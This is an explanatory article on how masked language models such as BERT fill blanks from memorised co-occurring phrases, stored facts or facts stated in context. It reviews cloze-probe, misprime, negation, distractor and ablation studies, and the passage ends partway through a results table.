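# Memorised phrases and facts in context: co-occurrence shortcuts in masked language models

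## How a masked language model fills a blank, and what a co-occurrence shortcut is

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict words that have been blanked out of ordinary text, using the words on both sides of each blank. BERT, which researchers at Google introduced in 2018, is the best-known example, and RoBERTa is a later model with the same basic design. Most chatbots instead use next-word models, which predict each word from only the words before it.

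A network can fill a blank well in two ways. Suppose a text states that Ana sits in the US Congress and later contains the sentence "Ana is a member of [MASK]", where [MASK] marks the blank. The network can use the earlier statement to fill in "Congress", or it can fill in "parliament" because that word often followed "member of" in the training text. The second way is a co-occurrence shortcut, which means filling a blank with a word because it often appeared with the nearby words in training, regardless of what the sentence as a whole implies. The shortcut usually gives the right word for a familiar phrase, which is why training produces it and why it is hard to spot.

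Masked models are small by 2026 standards but still heavily used as encoders, networks that turn a text into numbers for sorting, tagging or searching. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, attribute this partly to the fact that encoders can process a large volume of text with orders of magnitude less computation than large next-word models. On text classification, a fine-tuned encoder can match a next-word model a hundred times its size. ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder, reads up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, where BERT stops at 512. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted it to medical text in English and French. With longer inputs, a fact can be much further from the blank it bears on, which matters if a network has a locality bias, a tendency to use words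 near the blank more than distant ones.

Masked diffusion language models, a newer use of the same idea, write text by starting from masked positions and filling them in over several steps. In their textbook chapter *Masked Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still describe masked models as unsuited to generating text. This is true of BERT and its descendants but not of the diffusion models.

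### Training, step by step

Training starts by cutting the text into tokens. Most common words are one token each, and rarer words break into pieces. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which becomes "prepo", "ster" and "ous". BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with the mask token, swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged, and the network had to predict the original token in every case. They didn't mask every picked token because the mask token never appears when people later fine-tune the model for a task such as classification, so a network that had learned to make predictions only at mask tokens would be badly prepared.

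For each picked position the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program then compares these probabilities with the original text and computes the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the hidden tokens i

Here xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the masked text. With natural logarithms, a hidden token adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gave it probability 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, write the objective as a sum of this kind. Jurafsky and Martin divide by the number of hidden tokens, which changes the scale of the loss but not the aim. Training adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text. BERT's training covered a corpus of about 3.3 billion words roughly 40 times.

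The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the hidden word, not on how the network arrived at it. A probability of 0.9 adds the same amount to the loss whether the network used the whole paragraph or only the two neighbouring words.

### Why a familiar phrase usually stays in view

Suppose "parliament" is randomly selected for prediction in the phrase "member of parliament". If every token has an independent 15% chance of selection, "member" and "of" both remain visible next to the blank in about 72% (0.85 × 0.85) of the cases where the network is trained to predict "parliament". The whole phrase is hidden in only about 2% of them.

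*PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a single word. A tokenizer may split "eigenvalue" into "e-igen-val-ue". If only "igen" is masked, a model can predict it from the other pieces without using the rest of a sentence about matrices. Wettig and colleagues give the example of "Hong Kong", where a model that sees "Kong" needs no further context to predict "Hong". Levine and colleagues propose PMI-Masking, which masks every token of such a phrase together.

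Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026) note in *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* that random selection is still the convention. Masking rates vary more than they once did, from 15 to 40% according to Clavié and colleagues. At 40%, the two words before "parliament" are both left unmasked only 36% of the time. Even then, training includes a very large number of blanks that a network can fill from the neighbouring words alone. The network could therefore learn a shortcut, but whether a given network has done so must be tested empirically.

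### Measuring how strongly two words go together

Some words keep company far more than others, and any study of shortcuts needs a number for this. The usual one is pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often x and y occur together, and the bottom is how often they would do so by chance. A PMI of zero means the words are independent, and a positive PMI means they occur together more often than expected by chance.

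*Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, works through a small table of 11,716 co-occurrences from Wikipedia. "Cherry" appears in 486 of them, "pie" in 512, and both in 442. Chance would produce about 21 co-occurrences of the two (486 × 512 / 11,716). The actual count is roughly 20.8 times the expected count, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 4.38, is their PMI. "Information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times in the same table, nine times as often as "cherry" and "pie", but their PMI is only 0.09. Both words are so frequent in the table that chance accounts for nearly all of their co-occurrences.

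PMI and raw frequency can therefore rank phrases very differently. In BERT's training text, Levine and colleagues counted "book is" 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" 849 times. By PMI, the rarer pair ranks around 16,000th and the more common one around 760,000th. A known weakness of PMI is that very rare words tend to get very high values. Levine and colleagues considered only phrases that occur more than ten times.

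A line of algebra connects PMI to the training loss:

log p(y | x) = log p(y) + PMI(x, y)

If x is the only clue, the loss is lowest when the network's probability for y equals p(y | x), the left-hand side. A word can be the most likely filler because it appears with the phrase much more often than chance would predict, or because it is common everywhere. PMI measures only the first of these, so it is a good guide to which phrases are fixed expressions but a poorer guide to which word a network will put in the blank.

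### Cloze prompts and the LAMA benchmark

A cloze prompt is a sentence with one or more blanks for the model to fill. It has the same form as a masked model's training examples, so researchers can query the model without training it further. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used cloze prompts to test which facts BERT and several other models had learned.

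Their benchmark, LAMA (for "LAnguage Model Analysis"), represents most of its facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. The team wrote a template for each relation in its two main fact collections. The template for "born in" turns the Dante triple into "Dante was born in [MASK]." The answer has to be a single token, and the model ranks it against about 21,000 candidates. The main score is precision at one, the percentage of prompts for which the model ranks the right word first. Because the prompt does not contain the answer, LAMA tests stored facts, meaning facts that the model can supply from training.

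BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, scored 32.3 on T-REx, the largest collection in the benchmark, with 41 relations. Petroni and colleagues calculated that a system that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answers for the relation would score 22.0. They also warned that BERT might answer correctly only because it had learned which objects co-occur with which subjects.

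One of their prompts is similar to Ana's case. For "Gordon Scholes is a member of the [MASK] political party", BERT-large ranked "Labour" first, then "Conservative", "Green" and "Liberal". The right answer, "Labor" in the Australian spelling, came fifth. One prompt is not enough to tell whether the ranking reflects a half-stored fact about Scholes or just the party names that appear most often in such phrases.

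### Phrase, stored fact and fact in context

A masked language model can fill a blank from three sources. It can use a memorised phrase, which matches the wording around the blank regardless of the sentence's subject. It can use a stored fact about that particular subject, learned in training. Or it can use a fact in context, which comes from the input text.

A researcher can see the difference by changing the input. If she replaces one person's name with another, an answer based on the phrase stays the same, while an answer based on a stored fact should change. If she deletes the sentence that states the fact, the model no longer has the information needed for an answer based on context. An invented person, such as Ana, is useful here because the model cannot have learned any facts about her in training.

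*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022), whose test models include the masked model RoBERTa, distinguishes two shortcuts that can be mistaken for stored knowledge. In pattern-object co-occurrence, the model gives the word that appears most often with the wording, such as "was born in", regardless of the subject. In subject-object co-occurrence, it gives the word that appears most often with the subject, regardless of the wording. A model using the second shortcut might complete "Barack Obama was born in [MASK]" with the place that appeared most often with his name. Swapping the name would not expose this shortcut, because the answer depends on the name even though it ignores "born".

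Associations of this kind are also less useful than facts for reasoning. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), which concerns stored facts in next-word models, compared training on two styles of text that carried the same made-up facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. A model trained on plain narrative text could answer simple questions but did poorly at combining two facts, while one trained on text that referred to the facts less directly could do both. A correct answer to a simple cloze prompt is therefore weak evidence that the network has stored a fact it can reason with.

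Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a next-word model, completes correctly. Earlier work had treated these completions as recall of stored facts, but Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of them probably rest on some surface cue, such as a name that sounds Korean or a place that usually follows "was born in". Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish recalled facts from answers based on surface cues. The figure of 510 comes from one next-word model and depends on the filters used to detect cues, so it does not carry over to BERT.

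*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* is the plainest demonstration that context matters for a masked model. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave BERT-large the LAMA prompts again, adding up to five relevant sentences from Wikipedia, without further training. The average score rose from 30.5 to 63.6. The table compares some of their results with the subject-blind baseline from the original LAMA study. All figures are precision at one.

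| Kind of fact | Commonest answers, ignoring the subject | BERT-large, prompt alone (stored facts) | BERT-large, with relevant text (facts in context) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1.9 | 1.4 | 98.1 |
| Place of birth | 4.6 | 16.1 | 70.6 |
| T-REx, one subject to one object | 1.8 | 74.5 | 91.1 |
| T-REx, many subjects to one object | 23.9 | 34.2 | 67.3 |
| T-REx, many subjects to many objects | 22.0 | 24.3 | 52.4 |

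Dates of birth stand out in the table. BERT has almost none of them stored, and no single year dominates after "was born in", so little competes with the date in the text, and the model nearly always uses it. In the bottom row, by contrast, BERT without context barely beats a system that ignores the subject, and relevant text raises its accuracy only to about half. The remaining errors can't simply be attributed to phrases overriding stated facts, because the Wikipedia passages didn't always contain the answer and relations of this kind can have several correct answers. The table does show that a masked model can use a fact in context without any special training, but it leaves open when the model fails to do so.

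### Ana and the parliament

The full version of the invented example is "Ana was elected to the US Congress. Ana is a member of [MASK]." If the training text contains "member of parliament" 900 times and "member of congress" 100 times, and we ignore every other continuation, the odds based on the phrase alone are 9 to 1 for "parliament".

The first sentence points the other way. Let it favour "congress" by 20 to 1, meaning that it is twenty times as likely to come before this blank when the hidden word is "congress". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, multiplies the two:

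odds of "parliament" against "congress" = 9 × 1/20 = 0.45

"Congress" is still the more likely answer, with a probability of 20/29, or about 69%, although the phrase raises the probability of "parliament". It makes sense to use the phrase, because the 9 to 1 ratio is real information about the training text, and a predictor that ignored it would do worse on average.

The mistake comes from giving the first sentence too little weight. A simple way to represent this is to raise its evidence to a power a between 0 and 1:

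odds of "parliament" against "congress" = 9 / 20ᵃ

The sentence has its full effect at a = 1 and none at a = 0. At a = 0.5, the factor of 20 falls to about 4.5, so "parliament" is still favoured by about 2 to 1. The answer changes when 20ᵃ equals 9, at a of about 0.73. A predictor could therefore make substantial use of the first sentence and still fill the blank wrongly.

The stronger the evidence, the more of it a model has to neglect before its answer flips to "parliament". A human reader would take election to Congress as close to conclusive, say 1,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. At those odds, "parliament" wins only if the power drops below about 0.32.

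The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A network does not store a table of counts or multiply odds, and the power a only summarises how much its output depends on one source or the other.

With two equally likely candidates and no other clue, the average loss on this blank is 0.69. Using only the two words before the blank, the network can cut the loss to 0.33, less than half. The 100 cases of "congress" account for about 71% of what remains. Training therefore still encourages the network to use sentences like the first one about Ana, but most of that incentive comes from the one blank in ten where the answer is "congress", and only when the surrounding text reveals which legislature is meant.

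## Tests that add misleading or helpful words to the context

Researchers can test what a model's answer depends on by adding words to the input and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these tests begin with a cloze prompt that the model completes correctly. The researchers then add something a human reader would disregard, such as a stray word or a sentence about somebody else. If the answer changes, its original basis was weak. It is harder to tell what the new answer is based on, because the model may be copying the added words.

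### Misprimes and stored facts

Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a misleading word placed before a cloze prompt, called a misprime, changes a model's answer. They borrowed the method from psychology, where a person who sees the word "dog" and then has to name an animal may answer "wolf". They put a wrong word and a question mark in front of LAMA's prompts, so that "Birds can [MASK]" became "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". A person would ignore "Talk?" and answer "fly", but BERT-large answers "talk".

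Like LAMA itself, the misprimed version tests stored facts. The only model that Kassner and Schütze misprimed was BERT-large, a masked model. They used four kinds of misprime. For the prompt "Munich is located in [MASK]", these were:

- Random word: "Dinosaurs?"
- Same-relation word: "Somalia?", the right answer to another prompt about the same relation.
- Runner-up: "Prussia?", a word that BERT-large itself ranked highly for this prompt, though with a probability at least 30% below that of the right answer.
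- Distant runner-up: "Prussia?" again, with 20 short neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between it and the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that BERT-large lost under each condition.

| Kind of fact | Prompts | Random word | Same-relation word | Runner-up | Distant runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Date of birth | 25 | 72.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
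| Place of death | 88 | 14.8 | 47.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| T-REx, one subject to one object | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many subjects to one object | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many subjects to many objects | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Common-sense facts (ConceptNet) | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Reworded quiz questions (SQuAD) | 51 | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |

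Kassner and Schütze misprimed only prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. On T-REx, which supplies more than 90% of the prompts, even a random word lowers accuracy by 13 to 27 points. Using the model's runner-up answer instead lowers it by a further 17 to 38 points, and this difference is a fairer measure of how much the misprime's meaning matters. Misprimes also lower accuracy in the distant condition, where they are not next to the prompt, but the longest of these inputs had only 89 tokens.

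The published examples include log-probabilities, and if these are natural logarithms, they show how much a misprime changes the odds between two answers. BERT-large preferred "fly" to "talk" by about 10 to 1 until "Talk?" was added in front, when it preferred "talk" by about 10 to 1. That one word shifted the odds by a factor of roughly 100. "Pigeon?" shifted the odds for "A beagle is a type of [MASK]" by a factor of about 50, which was not quite enough to change the answer because BERT-large had favoured "dog" over "pigeon" by about 55 to 1.

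Narrow leads between candidate answers may explain the near-total loss on places of birth. BERT-large correctly completed "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of [MASK]" with "Moscow", but only by about 1.5 to 1 over "Kiev". Almost any misleading word would have overturned a lead that small. The correct answer looks more like a lucky guess among Russian-sounding cities than a stored fact, although one example can't show whether this is true of all 386 prompts.

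### Why a relevant passage helps and a stray word hurts

In 2020, Petroni and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to LAMA's prompts and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Relevant passages more than doubled BERT-large's average score. They also tested passages that should mislead the model, giving each prompt a passage meant for another prompt about the same relation. Each of these passages contained a plausible wrong answer but was about a different subject. They lowered BERT-large's average only from 30.5 to 30.0.

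The input format accounted for much of the difference. BERT can take its input as two segments, with a separator token between them and a different label on each. Petroni and colleagues put the prompt in one segment and the passage in the other. When they joined the two into a single segment, the misleading passages lowered BERT-large's score by 12.4 points, about 41% of its original value.

They trace the protection to a second task in BERT's original training, called next-sentence prediction, in which the network predicts whether one piece of text really followed another. BERT may have learned to use a segment less when it looks unrelated. Its next-sentence classifier labelled only 10 to 14% of the misleading passages as genuine continuations, against 89 to 99% of the relevant ones. RoBERTa's training omitted this task, and misleading passages hurt its performance more. RoBERTa differs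 from BERT in other ways too, so the comparison supports the explanation without proving it. The protection also doesn't extend to every bad passage. When another language model wrote passages about the subject, BERT classified at least 95% of them as genuine continuations, and its average with them fell to 29.0.

The two studies nearly agree when their conditions match. A misleading passage, like a same-relation misprime, contains the right answer to another prompt about the same relation. The passages lowered BERT-large's score by about 41% when they shared a single segment with the prompt, and the misprimes, which Kassner and Schütze inserted at the start of the prompt, lowered it by 21 to 55% on T-REx. The comparison is loose because the 41% is a net figure that includes answers the passages happened to correct.

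Some of the apparent robustness also arises because Petroni and colleagues scored every prompt, including the roughly 70% that BERT-large already got wrong and that no passage could make worse. On T-REx, with separate segments, misleading passages changed the answer from right to wrong on 3.7% of all prompts and from wrong to right on 3.3%. BERT-large originally had about 32% right, so it lost roughly one in nine of its correct answers.

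Both the gains and the losses would occur if the model simply copied a word of the right kind from its input. It would copy the answer from a relevant passage and the wrong word from a misprime. Relevant passages improved the answers to 34.0% of T-REx prompts, and in nearly all of those cases (32.6% of prompts) the passage contained the answer. Much of the gain therefore doesn't require the model to work out what the passage states about the subject. But copying can't explain all of the gain, because when the team used a search engine to find the passages, 3.2% of prompts improved even though the answer was not in the text.

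### When a related word helps and when it distracts

Whether an added word helps or hurts depends on how much the rest of the sentence already reveals about the masked word. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured this for the masked models BERT-base and BERT-large. They took 2,112 target words, each with one related and one unrelated word, from a large psychology experiment. They masked each target in sentences from short stories and put either the related or the unrelated word in front of the sentence. For the target "pilot", for example, they compared "airplane. I wanted to become a [MASK]" with "table. I wanted to become a [MASK]".

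Their measure uses surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability:

facilitation = surprisal(target, after unrelated word) − surprisal(target, after related word)

A positive value means that the related word helped more than the unrelated one. They measured how constraining each sentence was by averaging the probabilities that the two models gave to their own most likely completions, then sorted the sentences into ten levels, from nearly open to nearly certain.

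Related words helped most in open sentences and helped less as the sentences became more constraining. In highly constraining sentences, they often made the target word less likely. One sentence described a young artist who spent many hours a day [MASK], where the original word was "painting". BERT-large gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the unrelated word "champagne" but 0.10 after the related word "drawing", a facilitation of about −3 bits. The probability of "drawing" itself rose to 0.88. From the eighth level of constraint up, a single related word raised BERT-base's probability for the target, compared both with an unrelated word and with no added word, in at most 49% of cases.

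A target that starts near certainty has little room to rise, so some decline was inevitable. The comparison with unrelated words partly addresses this problem, because "painting" stayed in first place with "champagne" but not with "drawing". The target is also just the word that appeared in the story, not a stored fact or a fact in context, and "drawing" would have been a sensible answer. Still, the result matters for tests of stated facts because it shows that a related word nearby can displace an answer even when the text points strongly to it.

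### Words that should rule an answer out

In their other test, Kassner and Schütze changed the meaning of LAMA's prompts by inserting "not" or a similar word, as in "The theory of relativity was not developed by [MASK]", and compared the answers with those to the original prompts. A model that took the negation into account should rarely give the same answer to both. They tested two masked language models, BERT-base and BERT-large, and three models that are not masked, Transformer-XL and two versions of ELMo.

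BERT-large gave the same top answer to the original and negated versions of 45% of the T-REx prompts with many subjects to one object. One of the two ELMo models did so for 89%. BERT-large completed "Platonism is not named after [MASK]" with "Plato", and gave that word a higher probability than it did when the prompt lacked "not". Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly choose a word that co-occurs with the subject and ignore the negation.

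*Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to other small grammatical words, such as "or", "all" and "no", in three masked models. It listed the logically forbidden answers for 2,780 sentences. For example, "A mother is not a [MASK]" should not end in "woman", and "John was born in Berlin or in [MASK]" should not end in "Germany". BERT's first answer was forbidden in 41% of cases, compared with 32% for RoBERTa and 19% for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. ALBERT's low figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model tended to give similar answers whatever the sentence was about.

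To look for a reason, Kalouli and colleagues also compared the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent the words in a sentence. When the predicted word was closely related in meaning to the subject, such as a body part for "insects", its list had little similarity to those for "all" or "no". When the predicted word was unrelated to the subject, the similarity was higher. They infer that strongly related content words reduce the influence of grammatical ones. The inference draws on selected examples, and similarity is not the same as influence. Hiding the grammatical word and measuring how much the prediction worsens would be a more direct test.

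Kalouli and colleagues found that BERT predicted a forbidden answer more often for places in Texas, California, Arizona and Florida than for places in Indiana, Tennessee or Minnesota. They suggest this is because the training text contained more city and state pairs from the first group, but they did not count the pairs.

All these prompts test two things at once. "Birds cannot [MASK]" tests whether the model takes account of "cannot", but it also brings up a well-known stored fact, that birds can fly. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) repeat this objection from earlier work on negation by Gubelmann and Handschuh. They add that a negative sentence has a huge number of acceptable endings, so judging a model only by its first answer is harsh.

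Their own test, run on four masked models, puts all the necessary information in the input, so the models don't have to rely on stored facts. In one example, the first sentence says that Jessica, a dancer, likes to smoke, and the second is "She is happy to" followed by a blank. For each model, they kept only the combinations of name, job and verb for which the model filled the blank with the verb from the first sentence, here "smoke". Then they changed "likes" to "doesn't like", which rules out "smoke" as an answer.

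BERT-base still gave the forbidden verb 98.8% of the time, BERT-large 83.5%, RoBERTa-base 33.1% and RoBERTa-large 17.2%. As a control, Kletz and colleagues inserted the harmless word "very" into the second sentence of the original version. This changed BERT-large's answers more than the negation had, so even its small improvement over BERT-base is doubtful. RoBERTa-large passed most of the further checks. For example, when the second sentence was about a different person, the negation in the first correctly had little effect. An earlier comparison, *Life after BERT* (2022), also singled out RoBERTa-large, which changed its answers under negation in 33% of cases where BERT did not.

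So training on masked words does not rule out sensitivity to "not". The failures are harder to interpret because the forbidden verb appears in the first sentence, and BERT-base could be copying it from there without relying on a phrase it memorised in training.

### Distractors next to a stated fact

*Sorting through the noise* (Pandia and Ettinger, 2021) comes closest to testing whether other words can override a fact stated in the context. Pandia and Ettinger gave BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (a next-word model) short texts containing the information needed to fill the blank, then added irrelevant material to see whether the models still used that information. In an invented example with the same structure, the text states that Ana sits in the US Congress, mentions that her cousin once toured a parliament building, and ends "Ana is a member of [MASK]". The sentence about the cousin should not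 change the prediction.

By design, every model answered every item correctly without distractors, so accuracy started at 100%. It dropped sharply after a single related distractor. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell least, though Pandia and Ettinger plot the results without giving exact percentages. The models were especially sensitive to word position and to how similar a distractor was in meaning. Pandia and Ettinger concluded that the models' predictions rely largely on superficial cues in the context. The perfect starting scores are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because a model can use the same cues to answer correctly when the text is short and has no distractors.

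*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tests masked models on premises that contradict stored facts. In one example, the premise "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" comes before a sentence about what families would feed cats, and the model must choose between "fish" and "cabbages". Li and colleagues generated about 10,000 such items and tested small versions of three masked models, including MPNet, which adds a word-order task to BERT's training. The table gives the percentage of items in which each model preferred the word that fits the premise, which is "cabbages" in this example.

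| Text before the blank | Right answer | BERT | RoBERTa | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premise | fish | 35.2 | 47.2 | 36.6 |
| Because cats are carnivores | fish | 14.3 | 26.5 | 15.6 |
| If cats were vegetarians | cabbages | 34.2 | 61.4 | 66.9 |
| If cats were vegetarians, followed by "In reality" | fish | 39.4 | 57.3 | 58.1 |

RoBERTa and MPNet seem to follow the premise in every row but the last. In that row, the words "In reality" return the sentence to the real world, so the preference for "cabbages" should fall sharply, but it barely changes. With the same change, the preference of GPT-3, a much larger next-word model, fell from 71.3% to 28.0%. In these two masked models, the word "vegetarians" apparently makes "cabbages" more likely regardless of how the sentence uses it. BERT's preference was almost the same with the vegetarian premise as with no premise.

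Another version replaced "cats" with "pets", so that stored facts about cats could not help. The models read either "If the pets were vegetarians", which implies that they are not, or "Because the pets are vegetarians". These call for opposite answers, but BERT preferred "fish" in 53.0% of the items in both conditions. The rates for RoBERTa and MPNet differed between conditions by only about 4 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

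Li and colleagues also report that items with stronger stored knowledge showed a stronger response to the premise, with correlations of 0.61 or more. They describe both quantities as the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the same two words, measured without the premise for stored knowledge and with it for the response. The positive correlation could therefore mean only that the more probable word tends to stay more probable when the premise is added, which a co-occurrence shortcut would produce.

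### Copied word or memorised phrase

Memorised phrases do not necessarily cause the failures on misprimes. A co-occurrence shortcut supplies a word from training, whereas a misprime is already in the input. A model that answers "talk" after "Talk?" has made shallow use of its context, and it could do this without having memorised any phrase that links birds and talking. Kassner and Schütze suggested that BERT matches the current text against sentences from its training, recent context, or both.

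*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains how irrelevant words in the context can make a model less accurate even if it has memorised no link between those words and the subject of the question. The evidence comes from five next-word models answering mainly from stored facts, so it may not carry over to BERT. Putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the added sentence proposes no other capital. The paper traces part of the effect to a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word's position to another's. When the extra sentence was present, these heads promoted its words and passed on less support for the right answer from the question. Blocking about ten heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

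Some of the evidence from masked models shows more than copying from the prompt. After "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by [MASK]", BERT-large's second choice was "Google", which is not in the prompt and was not among its top three before. In Misra and colleagues' experiment, adding "pork" before a breakfast sentence sharply reduced the probability of "bacon", and the words that gained were other foods, not "pork". The word "cabbages" in Li and colleagues' test is also absent from the input. In each case a context word makes words associated with it more probable, and those associations most likely come from the training text.

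The runner-up misprimes, words that BERT-large already rated as likely for the prompt, support the same conclusion. On places of birth, they were more than twice as damaging as other place names, so what the model learned in training evidently made them more effective. But a word could already be likely because of a memorised phrase, an association with the person's name or a half-stored fact, and the test can't distinguish between these.

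### What a clean test needs

A test can show that a memorised phrase overrides a fact in context only if it changes the fact and keeps the wording around the blank the same. "Ana is a member of [MASK]" works for this because "parliament" and "congress" both fit. The researcher also has to know how often each phrase occurs in the model's training text. Without those counts, the researcher cannot tell whether a preference for "parliament" comes from the memorised phrase or from something else the model has learned about legislatures.

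The stated fact must settle the answer without containing either candidate word, or the model can succeed by copying. One text might say that Ana represents a district of Ohio in Washington, and the other that she represents Leeds at Westminster. Ana is invented so that the model has no stored facts about her. The researcher compares the odds of "parliament" against "congress" with no stated fact, with the Ohio fact, and with the Leeds fact. The odds with no stated fact measure how strongly the model favours one phrase by default, and the difference between the odds with the Ohio and Leeds facts measures how much it uses the text. If phrases override facts, errors should cluster in the Ohio texts, where the fact favours the rarer phrase. Over many pairs, errors should also become more common as the difference in frequency between the two phrases grows.

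A model could get a perfect score just by matching words, because "Westminster" is itself associated with "parliament". RoBERTa and MPNet seem to do this with vegetarians and cabbages. Attaching the same fact to somebody else, as Kletz and colleagues did with their second name, shows whether a model is doing this. If the text says that Ben represents Leeds and doesn't mention Ana's job, the answer for Ana should return to roughly what the phrase alone produces.

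None of these studies meets all the requirements. Li and colleagues come closest, with matched sentences and a premise that determines which of two words is correct, but the premise competes with a stored fact, and they didn't measure how often either phrase occurs. Pandia and Ettinger test stated facts more directly, but their distractors add competing material to the input.

Recent work on conflicts between stored facts and false statements in the input uses next-word models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 of these models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". On average, the models gave the stored capital about 30% of the time. Most models did so more often for frequently mentioned countries, but some of the larger ones did not show this pattern. The frequencies are for single names in a general collection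 of text, which may differ from the models' own training data.

Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's use of stored facts by 95 percentage points, so a result from a single template is weak evidence. Some small models hardly ever answered from memory when asked about a book's author, but only because they had never learned the answer. Following the text in that case doesn't show that a model can set aside a stored fact, so a test also needs a condition with no stated fact to check what the model already knows.

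Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test on a masked encoder in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would be feasible because Levine and colleagues have already counted phrases in BERT's training text.

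## Experiments that hide context words to see what a prediction depends on

Researchers can also hide part of the context and measure how much worse the prediction becomes, which shows how much the model depends on the hidden words. This avoids the copying problem that complicates misprimes, because it adds no new words to the input. But hiding several words also damages the sentence in ways unrelated to facts or phrases.

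### Four ways to choose the hidden words

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, ran an experiment of this kind on nearly 4.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The lead author, Shaobo Li, is a different Li from the one who tested premises about vegetarian cats. They tested only masked language models, most of which had Wikipedia in their training text, so the experiment concerns how models recover factual words from sentences they have probably seen, not how they use a newly stated fact.

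The team matched each sentence to a triple in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and hid the words for the triple's object. They then hid further words, chosen in one of four ways:

- Knowledge-dependent words name the subject and relation, which together allow only one object in Wikidata.
- Close words are those nearest the blank.
- Co-occurring words have the highest PMI with the object, counted over all Wikipedia sentences.
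- Random words serve as a control.

Within a sentence, every condition hid the same number of words, on average four out of 23.

One example sentence gives Columbus's birth dates and continues "died 20 May 1506 was an Italian explorer". The object is the date of death. The knowledge-dependent words are "Columbus" and "died", the close words are "died" and "was", and the co-occurring words are "Columbus" and "explorer".

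To score a prediction, Li and colleagues used the reciprocal rank of the right answer:

r = 1/rank if the right answer is in the model's top 100, otherwise 0

dependence = average of [ r(chosen words visible) − r(chosen words hidden) ]

This measure is called the average treatment effect, a term from statistics for the average difference that an intervention makes. In an invented example, a model ranks the true date first when it sees the rest of the sentence, and fourth when "Columbus" and "died" are hidden. The sentence then adds 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 to the total for dependence on knowledge-dependent words, before averaging. If hiding "died" and "was" instead moves the date down to 200th place, the sentence adds 1 − 1/200 = 0.995 to the total for dependence on close words. The measure mostly reflects changes near the top of the list. A fall from first to second place adds 0.5, while a fall from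 tenth to hundredth adds only 0.09.

The table gives the results for seven of the 17 models. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the model ranked the hidden object first when all the other words were visible.

| Model | Accuracy | Close | Co-occurring | Knowledge-dependent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 36.2 | 0.409 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.108 |
| BERT-large | 36.9 | 0.411 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
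| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 50.3 | 0.448 | 0.231 | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| SpanBERT-large | 52.2 | 0.368 | 0.238 | 0.135 | 0.116 |
| RoBERTa-base | 35.1 | 0.393 | 0.209 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.8 | 0.396 | 0.216 | 0.136 | 0.099 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (version 2) | 47.6 | 0.434 | 0.380 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

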